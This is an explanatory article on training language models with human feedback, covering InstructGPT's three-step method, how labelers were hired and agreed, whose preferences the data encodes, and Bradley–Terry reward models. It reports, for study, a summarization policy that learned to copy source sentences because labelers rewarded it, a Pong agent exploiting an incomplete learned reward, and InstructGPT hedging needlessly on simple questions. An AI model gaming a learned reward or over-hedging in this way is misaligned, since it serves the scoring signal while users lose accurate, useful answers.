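# Training language models on human preference data with PPO: the InstructGPT method

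## What does it mean to align a language model with human feedback?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine learning model on people's judgments of its output. People compare the model's outputs, a separate network learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and the model is then trained to produce outputs that the network scores highly. In 2022, OpenAI used this method to turn GPT-3, a model that continues text, into InstructGPT, a family of models that follow written instructions. OpenAI used nearly the same method to train the chatbot ChatGPT, which it released at the end of that year.

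Aligning a model, in this setting, means getting it to act as its user intends. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) include both intentions the user states, such as a limit of two paragraphs, and intentions that usually go unstated, such as that the answer should be true. Their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the researchers and the labelers they paid to write and judge responses, and they do not claim to have captured "human values".

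### Predicting text and following instructions

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. Given a run of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, a program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text $x$ of $T$ tokens is therefore a product with one factor for each token, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains:

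$$p_\theta(x) = p_\theta(x_1) \cdot p_\theta(x_2 \mid x_1) \cdot p_\theta(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2) \cdots p_\theta(x_T \mid x_1, \dots, x_{T-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining runs the model over a huge body of text, most of it from the web, and changes the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Nothing in this objective refers to a user.

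A pretrained model treats a request as the start of a document and produces a likely continuation. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through RLHF and related training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

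GPT-3 behaved the same way. When Ouyang and colleagues asked it, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels in time to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments. This was a reasonable guess at how a web page would continue, since a page with one writing exercise often has several. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave a similar example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). He said that GPT-3, when asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might write about gravity, relativity and the Big Bang.

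Ouyang and colleagues call the language modeling objective *misaligned* because GPT-3 was trained at "predicting the next token on a webpage from the internet", while its users wanted it to "follow the user's instructions helpfully and safely". The term describes the training objective rather than the model's skill, so a larger model can predict web pages better and its objective will still be misaligned.

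GPT-3 could sometimes do these tasks without help. When Ouyang and colleagues asked it what a certain list was for in a piece of code, the sample they print gives four multiple-choice options and no answer, but they report that GPT-3 answered the question about half the time. They chose the prompts in these examples to make a point, but did not choose the outputs. Users could make an answer more likely with a few-shot prompt, which puts some worked examples before the request so that an answer becomes the most likely continuation. The problem was that users had to do this extra work. Two of the researchers each spent an hour competing to find the best such opening for GPT-3.

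### The working vocabulary

The user's text is the prompt, $x$, and the model's reply is the response, $y$. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) point out in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that a language model already fits this definition. When the prompt is fixed as the beginning of the text and the model samples the rest, the model is a policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses. A reward is a number that measures how good an action was, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the average reward. In RLHF, the reward comes from a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score.

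Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a simpler kind of training. It continues training the pretrained model to predict the next token, using the same loss, on a small set of example responses that someone considers worth imitating.

RLHF also needs a way to measure how far the policy has moved from where it started. Developers keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and compare the two sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

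$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

Suppose that only three words can follow "The film was", and that training has shifted the probabilities like this:

| | good | fine | bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, $Q$ | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Policy, $P$ | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With natural logarithms, "good" contributes $0.8 \ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.376$, and "fine" and "bad" each contribute $0.1 \ln(0.1/0.25) = -0.092$. These sum to a divergence of about 0.19. The divergence would be zero if the rows were identical, and it would rise to about 0.60 if the policy moved to 0.98 on "good" and 0.01 on each of the others.

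KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not a distance in the strict sense. Swapping the rows in the table gives 0.22 instead of 0.19. RLHF puts the policy first, so the average is taken over words the policy produces. Giving substantial probability to a word the reference model almost never uses therefore increases the divergence a lot. Dropping a word altogether increases it much less. If the policy gave "bad" no probability and kept the other two words in their old proportion, the divergence would be 0.29, but with the rows swapped it would be infinite.

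During training, a KL penalty lowers the reward as this divergence grows. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps the outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more likely to be accurate.

### Why people compare responses

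Stiennon and colleagues describe three problems with teaching a language model to write good answers by fine-tuning it on answers that people were paid to write. First, the training loss doesn't distinguish serious errors from minor ones. Suppose a labeler's summary includes "the landlord kept the deposit", and the model gives "kept" a probability of 0.6. The loss at that word is $-\ln 0.6$, about 0.51, whether the other 0.4 is on "retained", a synonym, or on "returned", which reverses the meaning, because the loss depends only on the probability of the word the labeler wrote. Second, the training pushes the model to reproduce every demonstration in the data, including the careless ones. Third, the model is trained to continue text that people wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes.

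A person comparing two complete summaries would immediately penalize "returned". Comparisons cover the whole response and provide information about what to avoid, which a set of good examples does not.

Comparisons are also easier for people to provide. Lambert treats it as a core intuition of the field that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The difference is clearest when people cannot demonstrate the task at all. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of robots with many joints and non-human bodies. People cannot show such a robot how to move, but they can judge which of two attempts looks better.

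Christiano and colleagues found that people were much more consistent when comparing than when scoring, which is a reason to have them compare responses rather than give each one a mark. Ziegler and colleagues also found fine-grained scores inconsistent in early trials, and on synthetic tasks they found comparisons almost as useful as scores.

Comparing texts is still hard, though. When Ziegler and colleagues themselves picked the best of four texts, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. A comparison also shows only which answer is better, so the preferred answer may still be bad.

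### The three steps and what each consumes

The InstructGPT procedure starts from a pretrained GPT-3 and goes through three rounds of training, each on its own data.

1. **Demonstrations.** Labelers write good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and supervised fine-tuning on these produces the SFT model. The labelers wrote most of the prompts too, because people using the ordinary GPT-3 seldom typed plain instructions.
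2. **Comparisons and the reward model.** For about 33,000 prompts, a labeler ranks between four and nine responses sampled from the models. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so one sitting yields anywhere from 6 to 36 comparisons. The reward model trains to predict the winner of each pair.
3. **Reinforcement learning with PPO.** This step takes about 31,000 prompts from OpenAI's customers and no human labels at all. The policy, which begins as a copy of the SFT model, writes a response, the reward model scores it, and PPO (proximal policy optimization, an algorithm that limits how much each update gains from changing the policy) adjusts the weights.

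The method is practical because the PPO step needs no new human labels. Reinforcement learning needs far more feedback than people can give, and Christiano and colleagues estimate that a learned reward reduces the human feedback required by roughly three orders of magnitude. But human judgment then reaches the policy only through the reward model, so the reward model's errors become part of what the policy is trained to maximize. Developers can collect comparisons on the new policy's responses and repeat the reward modeling and PPO training. For InstructGPT, most of the comparisons came from SFT models, and only some came from policies already trained with PPO.

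OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says that training with human feedback "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, and that it used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining. GPT-3 could already answer the code question half the time, which fits this view. Lambert holds a similar view but expects it to remain correct only for light training like this, since the leading developers now use a growing share of their compute for reinforcement learning.

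### From video games to instructions, 2017 to 2022

Researchers had trained agents on human scores and rankings for years before 2017, mostly on small problems. Christiano and colleagues, working at OpenAI and DeepMind, scaled the idea up to deep neural networks. A person watched two clips, each a second or two long, of an agent playing an Atari game or moving a simulated robot, and picked the better one. With 700 choices per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks, without access to the true reward. On seven Atari games, the results with 5,500 choices were more mixed. With 900 choices and less than an hour of a person's time, the researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a behavior for which nobody had a reward function.

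One failure in that paper matters for later work. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training, the learned reward captured only part of the task. In Pong, some of these agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) added expert demonstrations to give the agent a sensible starting point, then used preferences to improve on what it had learned by imitation. InstructGPT uses demonstrations and preferences in the same order.

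Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to pretrained language models, using PPO with a KL penalty to keep the policy close to its starting point. They used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. With 5,000 comparisons, the model learned to continue a passage in a given style well enough that people preferred its text to the untuned model's 86% of the time. Summarization went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the policies were what the researchers call "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the source but skipped the irrelevant opening. Labelers preferred these summaries to ones written by people, though not to the first three sentences of the article. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and some labelers apparently checked for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. The training had optimized what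 the labelers rewarded, which was not quite what the researchers wanted.

Stiennon and colleagues worked on the same problem with larger models and supervised the labelers much more closely. They started with a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries of Reddit posts, and people preferred the final model's summaries to the human-written ones.

Ouyang and colleagues replaced that single task with the prompts OpenAI's customers submitted, only about 4% of which asked for summaries. Nearly half asked for open-ended writing, which has no reference answer to imitate or check against. Labelers preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion.

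When OpenAI announced ChatGPT in November 2022, it said it had trained the model using InstructGPT's method, with slight differences in how it collected the data. RLHF has since become one part of a longer sequence that developers call post-training. Lambert divides that sequence into supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences (which includes RLHF), and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the last stage, a program checks the model's answer to a mathematics problem, for example, so the reward doesn't require a model of human preferences.

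## How is human preference data collected, and whose preferences is it?

A reward model learns whatever patterns are in its labelers' choices, including ones the researchers didn't want. OpenAI learned this from its first attempt at summarization. In response, its later projects adopted many of their practices for working with labelers, such as paid training, calibration questions and a shared chat room.

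### How labelers came to reward copying

Ziegler and colleagues sent their labeling to Scale AI, a company that supplies human labelers. In each task, a labeler saw a Reddit post or news article with four summaries and picked the best one. The researchers explained what they wanted with a few lines of instructions and about 100 comparisons of their own. For Reddit posts, the instructions said that a good summary is useful, accurate on the important points and understandable on its own, and that a bad one includes information that wasn't in the post.

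Scale checked freelancers' work with hidden test questions. A few trusted labelers answered a large number of tasks, and Scale kept the ones on which several of them agreed. It mixed these in with the freelancers' real tasks and dropped freelancers who did badly on them. This works only while freelancers can't tell the test questions from the real tasks. The two began to look different because the summaries in the test questions came from the original model, while those in the real tasks increasingly came from a policy that changed as it trained. Labels were also collected online, meaning that they were used to train the reward model while the policy was still learning from it. By the time Scale identified a poor labeler, some of that person's labels could already have been used.

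The resulting "smart copier" took whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% of the time on news. The researchers did not believe their model was that good, and concluded that the labelers had been judging something other than "the notion of quality we wanted our model to learn". The researchers thought they had missed the problem because collecting the data online made quality control harder.

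Their agreement figures fit this account. Two labelers picked the same Reddit summary out of four 46% of the time, compared with about 60% for two researchers. For a researcher and a labeler, the paper's appendix gives 38%, but its main text gives 46%. If the appendix is right, the labelers agreed with each other more than with the researchers, as one would expect if they shared a habit the researchers lacked, such as checking for copied text.

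The labelers had some reason to prefer copied summaries, however. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each policy on each dataset, and the copying policy's were accurate for 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles. A policy that started from supervised fine-tuning paraphrased much more, and its summaries were accurate for only 11 posts and 20 articles. Stiennon and colleagues later found that their more carefully trained labelers also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary. They examined 20 cases where the preference was strong. The human summary left out a key point in 13 of them and included information that wasn't in the article in 10, probably because news sites had written these "highlights" for people who had already seen the headline.

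The two projects got different results on Reddit posts. Ziegler's labelers chose the first three sentences over the human-written summary 97% of the time, whereas simple copying did poorly with Stiennon's labelers. The comparison isn't exact, because Stiennon and colleagues had removed very short human summaries, which were usually bad. Still, it suggests that the labeling problem was real on Reddit, and that much of the apparent problem on news came from the human summaries.

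### One comparison of two summaries

Stiennon and colleagues stopped collecting labels during training. Instead, they sent labelers large batches, retrained on everything collected so far, and repeated. They also started working with labelers directly, recruiting them through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge, and having them work on a website the team built. They paid labelers by the hour so that nobody earned more by rushing.

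The researchers first compared many summaries themselves and discussed disagreements with a handful of labelers, then wrote instructions for the rest. New labelers went through a paid training period on a common set of summaries. For some of these, the website immediately showed which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the labelers who met minimum requirements for speed and rate of agreement with them.

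One published comparison shows what the work was like. A woman planning her wedding writes that her mother left when she was 14. She is about to try on dresses in front of her future mother-in-law and is afraid that she will cry and offend her. She is also having trouble organizing her bridesmaids. Summary A says she doubts whether to try on dresses and whether her bridal party can get things done. Summary B says only that she expects to turn into a "blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law.

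Before seeing the post, the labeler reads each summary and writes down what it seems to mean, which the researchers call a "naive interpretation". This brings out ambiguities that someone who already knew the story would resolve without noticing. The labeler then reads the post and marks a 9-point scale that runs from confidence in one summary to confidence in the other. The instructions list essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style, with more weight on those near the top, but give no hard rules for balancing them. The choice is difficult here because Summary A covers more of the post but is inaccurate, since the woman never says she doubts whether to try on dresses, while Summary B is accurate but misses most of the story. Four labelers chose A and three chose B.

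Most comparisons went to only one labeler, so any disagreement between labelers would have gone unseen. To check quality, the researchers drew 10–20% of each labeler's questions from a shared pool, which they used to estimate each person's reliability and to show labelers where they had disagreed. The researchers also labeled some comparisons themselves, answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours, sometimes discussed disagreements by video call, and dismissed the weakest labelers. Most batches also included comparisons between human-written summaries and those of a fixed supervised model. Labelers' preference between the two stayed roughly constant over the months, which suggests that their standards did not drift.

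Each database entry consisted of the post, the two summaries and the labeler's choice. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 such comparisons, which took labelers thousands of hours. They are an uneven sample of the possible pairs, because the team decided what to compare along the way. The largest group, 12,779 comparisons, compares human-written summaries with those of an early supervised model, and another 11,346 compare two summaries from that model. In about 8,300, both summaries came from one of two policies trained with PPO.

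### One ranking for InstructGPT

Summaries are a narrow task. The prompts for InstructGPT could ask for anything, and some touched on sensitive subjects, so Ouyang and colleagues wanted labelers who would notice when a response was offensive or harmful. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, using a screening test with four criteria:

1. **Flagging sensitive text.** Candidates marked which prompts and responses could provoke strong negative feelings, and the researchers compared the marks with their own.
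2. **Ranking.** Candidates ranked several responses to a customer's prompt, again for comparison with the researchers' rankings.
3. **Writing.** Candidates answered sensitive prompts that needed a careful response, and the researchers graded the answers from 1 to 7.
4. **Self-assessment.** Candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they could recognize sensitive speech.

The researchers looked for applicants who agreed with them at least 75% of the time on which text was sensitive and on how to rank model outputs, and whose responses to sensitive prompts earned an average grade of 6 out of 7. They treated these as soft cutoffs. They also asked applicants which topics or cultural groups they could identify sensitive speech for, because they wanted a team that could collectively recognize offense to many groups and legally couldn't select people by demographic group. They couldn't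 score these answers objectively, so the final selection was a matter of judgment. They kept the team small to stay in close contact with people doing the job full time.

A labeler first reads the prompt and works out what its writer wanted, skipping it if that is too unclear. The labeler then sees the responses one at a time, gives each an overall rating from 1 to 7, and answers yes-or-no questions about whether it fails to follow the instruction, would be inappropriate from a customer assistant, makes up facts, contains sexual or violent content, denigrates a protected class, or gives harmful advice. The researchers originally asked whether a response was "potentially harmful", but dropped that question because labelers had to speculate too much about how someone would use the text.

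The next screen shows all the responses together, and the labeler ranks them from best to worst. The instructions encourage ties when two responses seem equally good. Only this ranking is used to train the reward model. Tied pairs are dropped, so a ranking of five responses with one tied pair gives nine comparisons instead of ten. The ratings and flags are used to evaluate the finished models.

### Where the prompts came from

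The three training sets differ in who wrote the prompts as well as in what labelers did with them.

| Training set | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written response |
| Rankings | 6,623 | 26,584 | An ordering of 4–9 responses |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

GPT-3's users seldom typed plain instructions, so labelers had to write the first ones. They made some up freely and based others on the uses people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models. A separate labeler first rewrote those descriptions in vague terms to protect the applicants' anonymity. OpenAI trained a first model on this data and released it for testing in early 2021. Customers then started typing instructions, and most of the later data came from their prompts.

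The demonstration set was less varied than its size suggests. For many tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet, labelers wrote one instruction with several worked examples. The researchers turned each worked example into a separate training item, with the others as context. Half of the responses to labelers' prompts were 18 tokens or shorter, although the prompts averaged 437 tokens. A typical demonstration was therefore a short answer to a long prompt, unlike the stories and essays that customers mostly asked for.

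Customers' prompts came only from the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models, where OpenAI notified users that it might train on what they typed. The researchers took at most about 200 prompts from any one customer, discarded prompts that shared a long opening, and removed personal information from the training set. They did not split any customer's prompts between the training and test sets. About 96% of the data was in English.

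### How often people agree

With two options, people choosing at random would agree half the time. In both projects, people agreed roughly three times out of four.

| Who chose | Project | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler and researcher | Summaries, one supervised model | 77% ± 2% |
| Two researchers | Summaries, one supervised model | 73% ± 4% |
| Two labelers | Summaries, training data | 72% |
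| Two training labelers | InstructGPT | 72.6% ± 1.5% |
| Two labelers from outside the training team | InstructGPT | 77.3% ± 1.3% |

Suppose every comparison has a right answer and each person independently finds it with probability $p$. Two people then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which equals 0.726 when $p$ is about 0.84. So two people would agree about 73% of the time if each were right about five times in six. But a comparison may not have a single right answer, as the wedding post shows.

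Labelers agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. Training had brought the labelers close to the researchers' standard, and most of the remaining disagreement came from the task itself. When the researchers discussed a comparison first, their agreement rose to about 95%. In the InstructGPT project, the outside labelers came from the same companies as the screened team but had not taken the screening test, and they agreed with one another slightly more than the screened team did. The test doesn't seem to have selected for agreement on ordinary comparisons.

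Agreement also depends on what people are comparing. Researchers agreed about 80% of the time when comparing a human-written summary with one from a supervised model, but only about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same PPO-trained policy, sampled with a good deal of randomness. This is a problem for a method that collects fresh comparisons on the policy's own outputs, because people find those hardest to judge.

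Where Stiennon and colleagues had enough overlapping labels, taking the most common answer of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the three had made independent mistakes, agreement would have risen to about 81% ($p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$ with $p = 0.72$). The shortfall suggests that labelers tend to make mistakes on the same comparisons, or that they share some preferences that the researchers don't.

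Both teams nevertheless collected only one label for most items. The money for three labels on one comparison would otherwise pay for one label on each of three different comparisons. For training, the wider sample is often more useful, since a reward model learns from many comparisons and random mistakes partly cancel out. Stiennon and colleagues similarly found that low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but that including them still made the reward model more accurate. Leaving out the labelers with poorer agreement didn't help either. They did use confidence to select the data for testing reward models, where noisy labels only make the results less reliable.

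Some of the disagreement arises because individuals are inconsistent in their own choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. This figure was 74% when they had first called one response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small and the task unusual, but the results suggest that two people may differ on a close comparison partly because neither has a settled view.

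*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds inconsistency in existing datasets too. In PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot conversations, the median annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they had rated. Similar prompts can receive answers of different quality, and numerical scores are less stable than comparisons. But because the finding describes the median annotator, it is harder to blame the inconsistency on a few careless people.

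### Whose preferences the labels record

Labelers' shared preferences don't cancel out in a large dataset the way random mistakes do, so it matters who the labelers are and what they are told to prefer. Ouyang and colleagues name several groups whose preferences shaped InstructGPT.

Nineteen of the roughly 40 contractors who labeled data for InstructGPT answered a voluntary survey. Among them, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Of the 21 labelers who answered a similar survey for the summarization project, 45% were American and 30% Filipino. Neither group resembles the population that now uses chatbots, but the surveys don't show how much the labelers' choices would differ from other people's.

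Ouyang and colleagues tested on a small scale whether reward models could predict the choices of labelers they hadn't been trained on. They divided their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the left-out group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for labelers in the training groups. The reward models had therefore learned mostly preferences that the labelers shared. But all the labelers had passed the same screening test and worked from the same instructions, so the result is weak evidence about people who hadn't.

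The researchers' own preferences enter the data through those instructions, through their answers in the chat room, and through hiring, since two of the four screening criteria measured agreement with them. Stiennon and colleagues explicitly defined their task as producing summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and hired labelers because they couldn't do enough comparisons themselves. This is fairly harmless for summaries of Reddit posts, but they warned that researchers' labels would probably be an inappropriate standard for tasks where people disagree about what a model should do. They said people from the affected groups should help define good behavior in those cases.

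Instructions to labelers can have unintended effects on a model. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to reward responses that admitted uncertainty, and they suspect this is partly why InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length on simple questions. When they asked what would happen if someone fired a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately.

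Customers influenced the data less directly, through the prompts they wrote. For most of the project, people got access to OpenAI's models from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, which biased the group toward the employees' contacts. Customers may also want something that is bad for their own users, such as a product that keeps those users on a site for as long as possible. Labelers saw only the text of the prompt and had to guess what its author wanted.

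The researchers' own preferences also conflicted between training and evaluation. While collecting training data, they told labelers to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, they told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which they describe as "what we really care about". Labelers could make an exception during evaluation when one response was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medical or legal advice.

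The researchers didn't put harmlessness first in training because they would have had to teach the model to refuse some requests. How much it should refuse depends on the application, and a model trained to refuse might also turn down innocent requests. They left this problem for later work. As a result, the reward model learned different priorities from the ones the researchers used to evaluate the finished model, and InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. Ouyang and colleagues call this perhaps their models' greatest limitation.

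Later work has measured how much the choice of labelers matters. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used MultiPref, a public dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. The two experts gave different verdicts on half of the items, counting cases in which only one of them declared a tie. On the 2,885 items where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts did too, the two groups still gave different verdicts 23.6% of the time and picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. On the full dataset, the rate of opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how one settles split votes.

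Yet when Jha ranked the six models in the dataset using the experts' comparisons and then the crowdworkers', the order was exactly the same. Averaging over thousands of comparisons had hidden the disagreement, and the fairly wide gaps between the models helped. Jha estimates that with ten models in the same range, changing the labelers would alter the order 86% of the time. Jha expects a reward model to inherit the disagreement because it trains on individual comparisons rather than averages, but did not test this.

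How a developer should treat such disagreement depends on where it comes from. Pooling labelers' answers makes sense if they are trying to answer the same question and sometimes make mistakes. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that many disagreements reflect different but valid readings or values, in which case pooling them into one reward favors some people's views over others'. It cites earlier evidence that majority votes can under-represent some demographic groups, and that changing the mix of labelers changes how the trained model behaves. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that with one label per item, a developer can't see where labelers disagree. They add that the average preference may be the wrong target, for instance when a text mainly affects a minority group.

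Conflicting labels can also make a reward model learn superficial cues, such as text formatting. This tended to happen when pairs with opposite preferences were mixed in early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built reward models from large preference datasets.

One solution is to require labelers to agree. *Cheems* (2025), a set of Chinese preference data and reward models, employed 29 full-time annotators with bachelor's degrees. Each completed about 40 three-way comparisons a day, or one every 12 minutes. Two people labeled each prompt independently and had to reach 90% agreement. They settled differences by discussing the written guidelines rather than their own opinions, and passed unresolved cases up a chain that ended with the developers. This should produce much cleaner data than InstructGPT's, but the data also reflects the labelers' own preferences less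 and those of whoever wrote the guidelines more.

### Experts, and labelers who use AI

As models have improved, fewer people can judge their answers, so developers have turned to specialists. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes platforms that place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI companies to teach and grade models.

Hiring experts doesn't remove disagreement between labelers. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle images as well as text, used experts paid 250 dollars an hour and collected three judgments on each item, but high agreement was still hard to achieve. Agreement improved when the experts were told to concentrate on major errors and omissions. Similarly, Ziegler and colleagues proposed in 2019 that labelers describe a problem instead of choosing a winner, because two people who disagree about which flaw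 in a summary is the worst may still both accept that each flaw is real.

Labelers now also have access to capable language models. InstructGPT's 40 contractors were few enough for the researchers to know individually. By September 2026, OpenAI had thousands of contractors, and Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several had been fired for using AI to do the work. A model trained on such labels learns another model's preferences, while the developer believes it is paying for human ones.

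Nobody knows how often crowdworkers use language models to write their answers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), including 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed answers that seemed to be written by a language model. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that others were missing it. Nine respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself. The paper also cites two earlier estimates that around a third of crowdworkers use language models for writing tasks. Automatic detectors are unreliable, and the most common warning signs, a recognizable style and suspiciously fast work, don't prove that a model was used.

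That survey concerns written answers, so it applies more directly to demonstrations than to rankings. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 annotators chose labels for subjective questions, some after seeing a language model's suggestion. The suggestions didn't make annotators faster, but they made them more confident, and annotators followed them often enough to change the overall distribution of answers significantly. Reviewing a model's judgment is therefore a poor substitute for judging independently, at least where several answers are defensible.

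*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes scoring workers on the information in their answers beyond what a language model could have supplied, instead of trying to detect model use. Copying from a model then earns nothing. Many developers now openly use a language model as the judge. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a survey of how developers build such data, attributes this shift partly to cost and partly to the fact that people often disagree too much on complex reasoning and coding for their labels to be a reliable standard.

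## How does a reward model turn comparisons into a score?

A comparison records which of two responses a labeler preferred, but PPO needs a number for a single response. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects comparisons to scores. It assumes that every response has a score and that the gap between two scores determines how often people choose one response over the other.

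### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

Let $r(x, y)$ be the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a labeler prefers response A to response B is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, A) - r(x, B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a large positive gap gives close to 100%. Rearranging the formula shows that the gap is the logarithm of the odds, $\ln \frac{P}{1-P}$, so each extra point multiplies the odds by $e$, or about 2.7. For example, Stiennon and colleagues found that the human-written summaries they had filtered out of their dataset scored at least 0.5 lower on average. A gap of 0.5 corresponds to odds of about 1.6 to 1 against them.

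Training looks for the scores that make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is a product with one factor for each comparison. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign gives a loss to minimize:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\, y_w,\, y_l)} \Big[ \ln \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big) \Big],$$

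where $y_w$ is the response the labeler chose, $y_l$ is the one they rejected and $\theta$ stands for the reward model's weights.

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the labeler should choose A with probability $1/(1 + e^{-0.8})$, or 69%. The loss is $-\ln 0.69 = 0.37$ if the labeler chose A and $-\ln 0.31 = 1.17$ if the labeler chose B. Training also adjusts the scores more when the choice is unexpected, because the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is equal in size to the probability the model gave to the choice the labeler didn't make. That probability is 0.31 if the labeler chose A and 0.69 if the labeler chose B.

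*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, points out that training the reward model is logistic regression on score differences. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a later method, applies the same loss to the policy itself.

Because the loss depends only on the difference between two scores, adding 5 to both changes nothing. Even adding a different constant for each prompt would leave the loss unchanged, since labelers never compare responses to different prompts. A score therefore has no natural zero. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced the summarization project with open models and trained each reward model from four random seeds. Across runs of the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the average score had a standard deviation of 2.4, while accuracy varied by only 0.3 percentage points.

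OpenAI's researchers chose the zero point by shifting all the scores after training the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues made the human-written reference summaries average zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with labelers' demonstrations. A positive score then means, roughly, that a response is better than the average human-written one. A known zero point also helps when the training program assigns some scores by rule. Huang and colleagues give −1 to any summary that doesn't end properly, which works as a penalty only if ordinary summaries usually score above −1.

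### From language model to reward model

A language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, and its last layer converts that list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To make a reward model, developers replace this last layer with one that outputs a single number, a weighted sum of the list. In Stiennon's model with 6.7 billion parameters, the list has 4,096 entries, so the new layer needs 4,096 weights. These weights start at random values, while the rest of the network starts from the SFT model. The random start and the order of the data both affect the result, so the researchers trained between three and ten versions and kept the one that did best on held-out comparisons.

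The network produces a number after every token, but only the one at the end of the response is used as the score. Huang and colleagues print the numbers for a summary that begins "Been with GF for". The first four are between −4.5 and −5.9, and the one at the end-of-text token is 0.65. The earlier numbers can't be read as a running assessment of the summary, because the training loss never applied to them.

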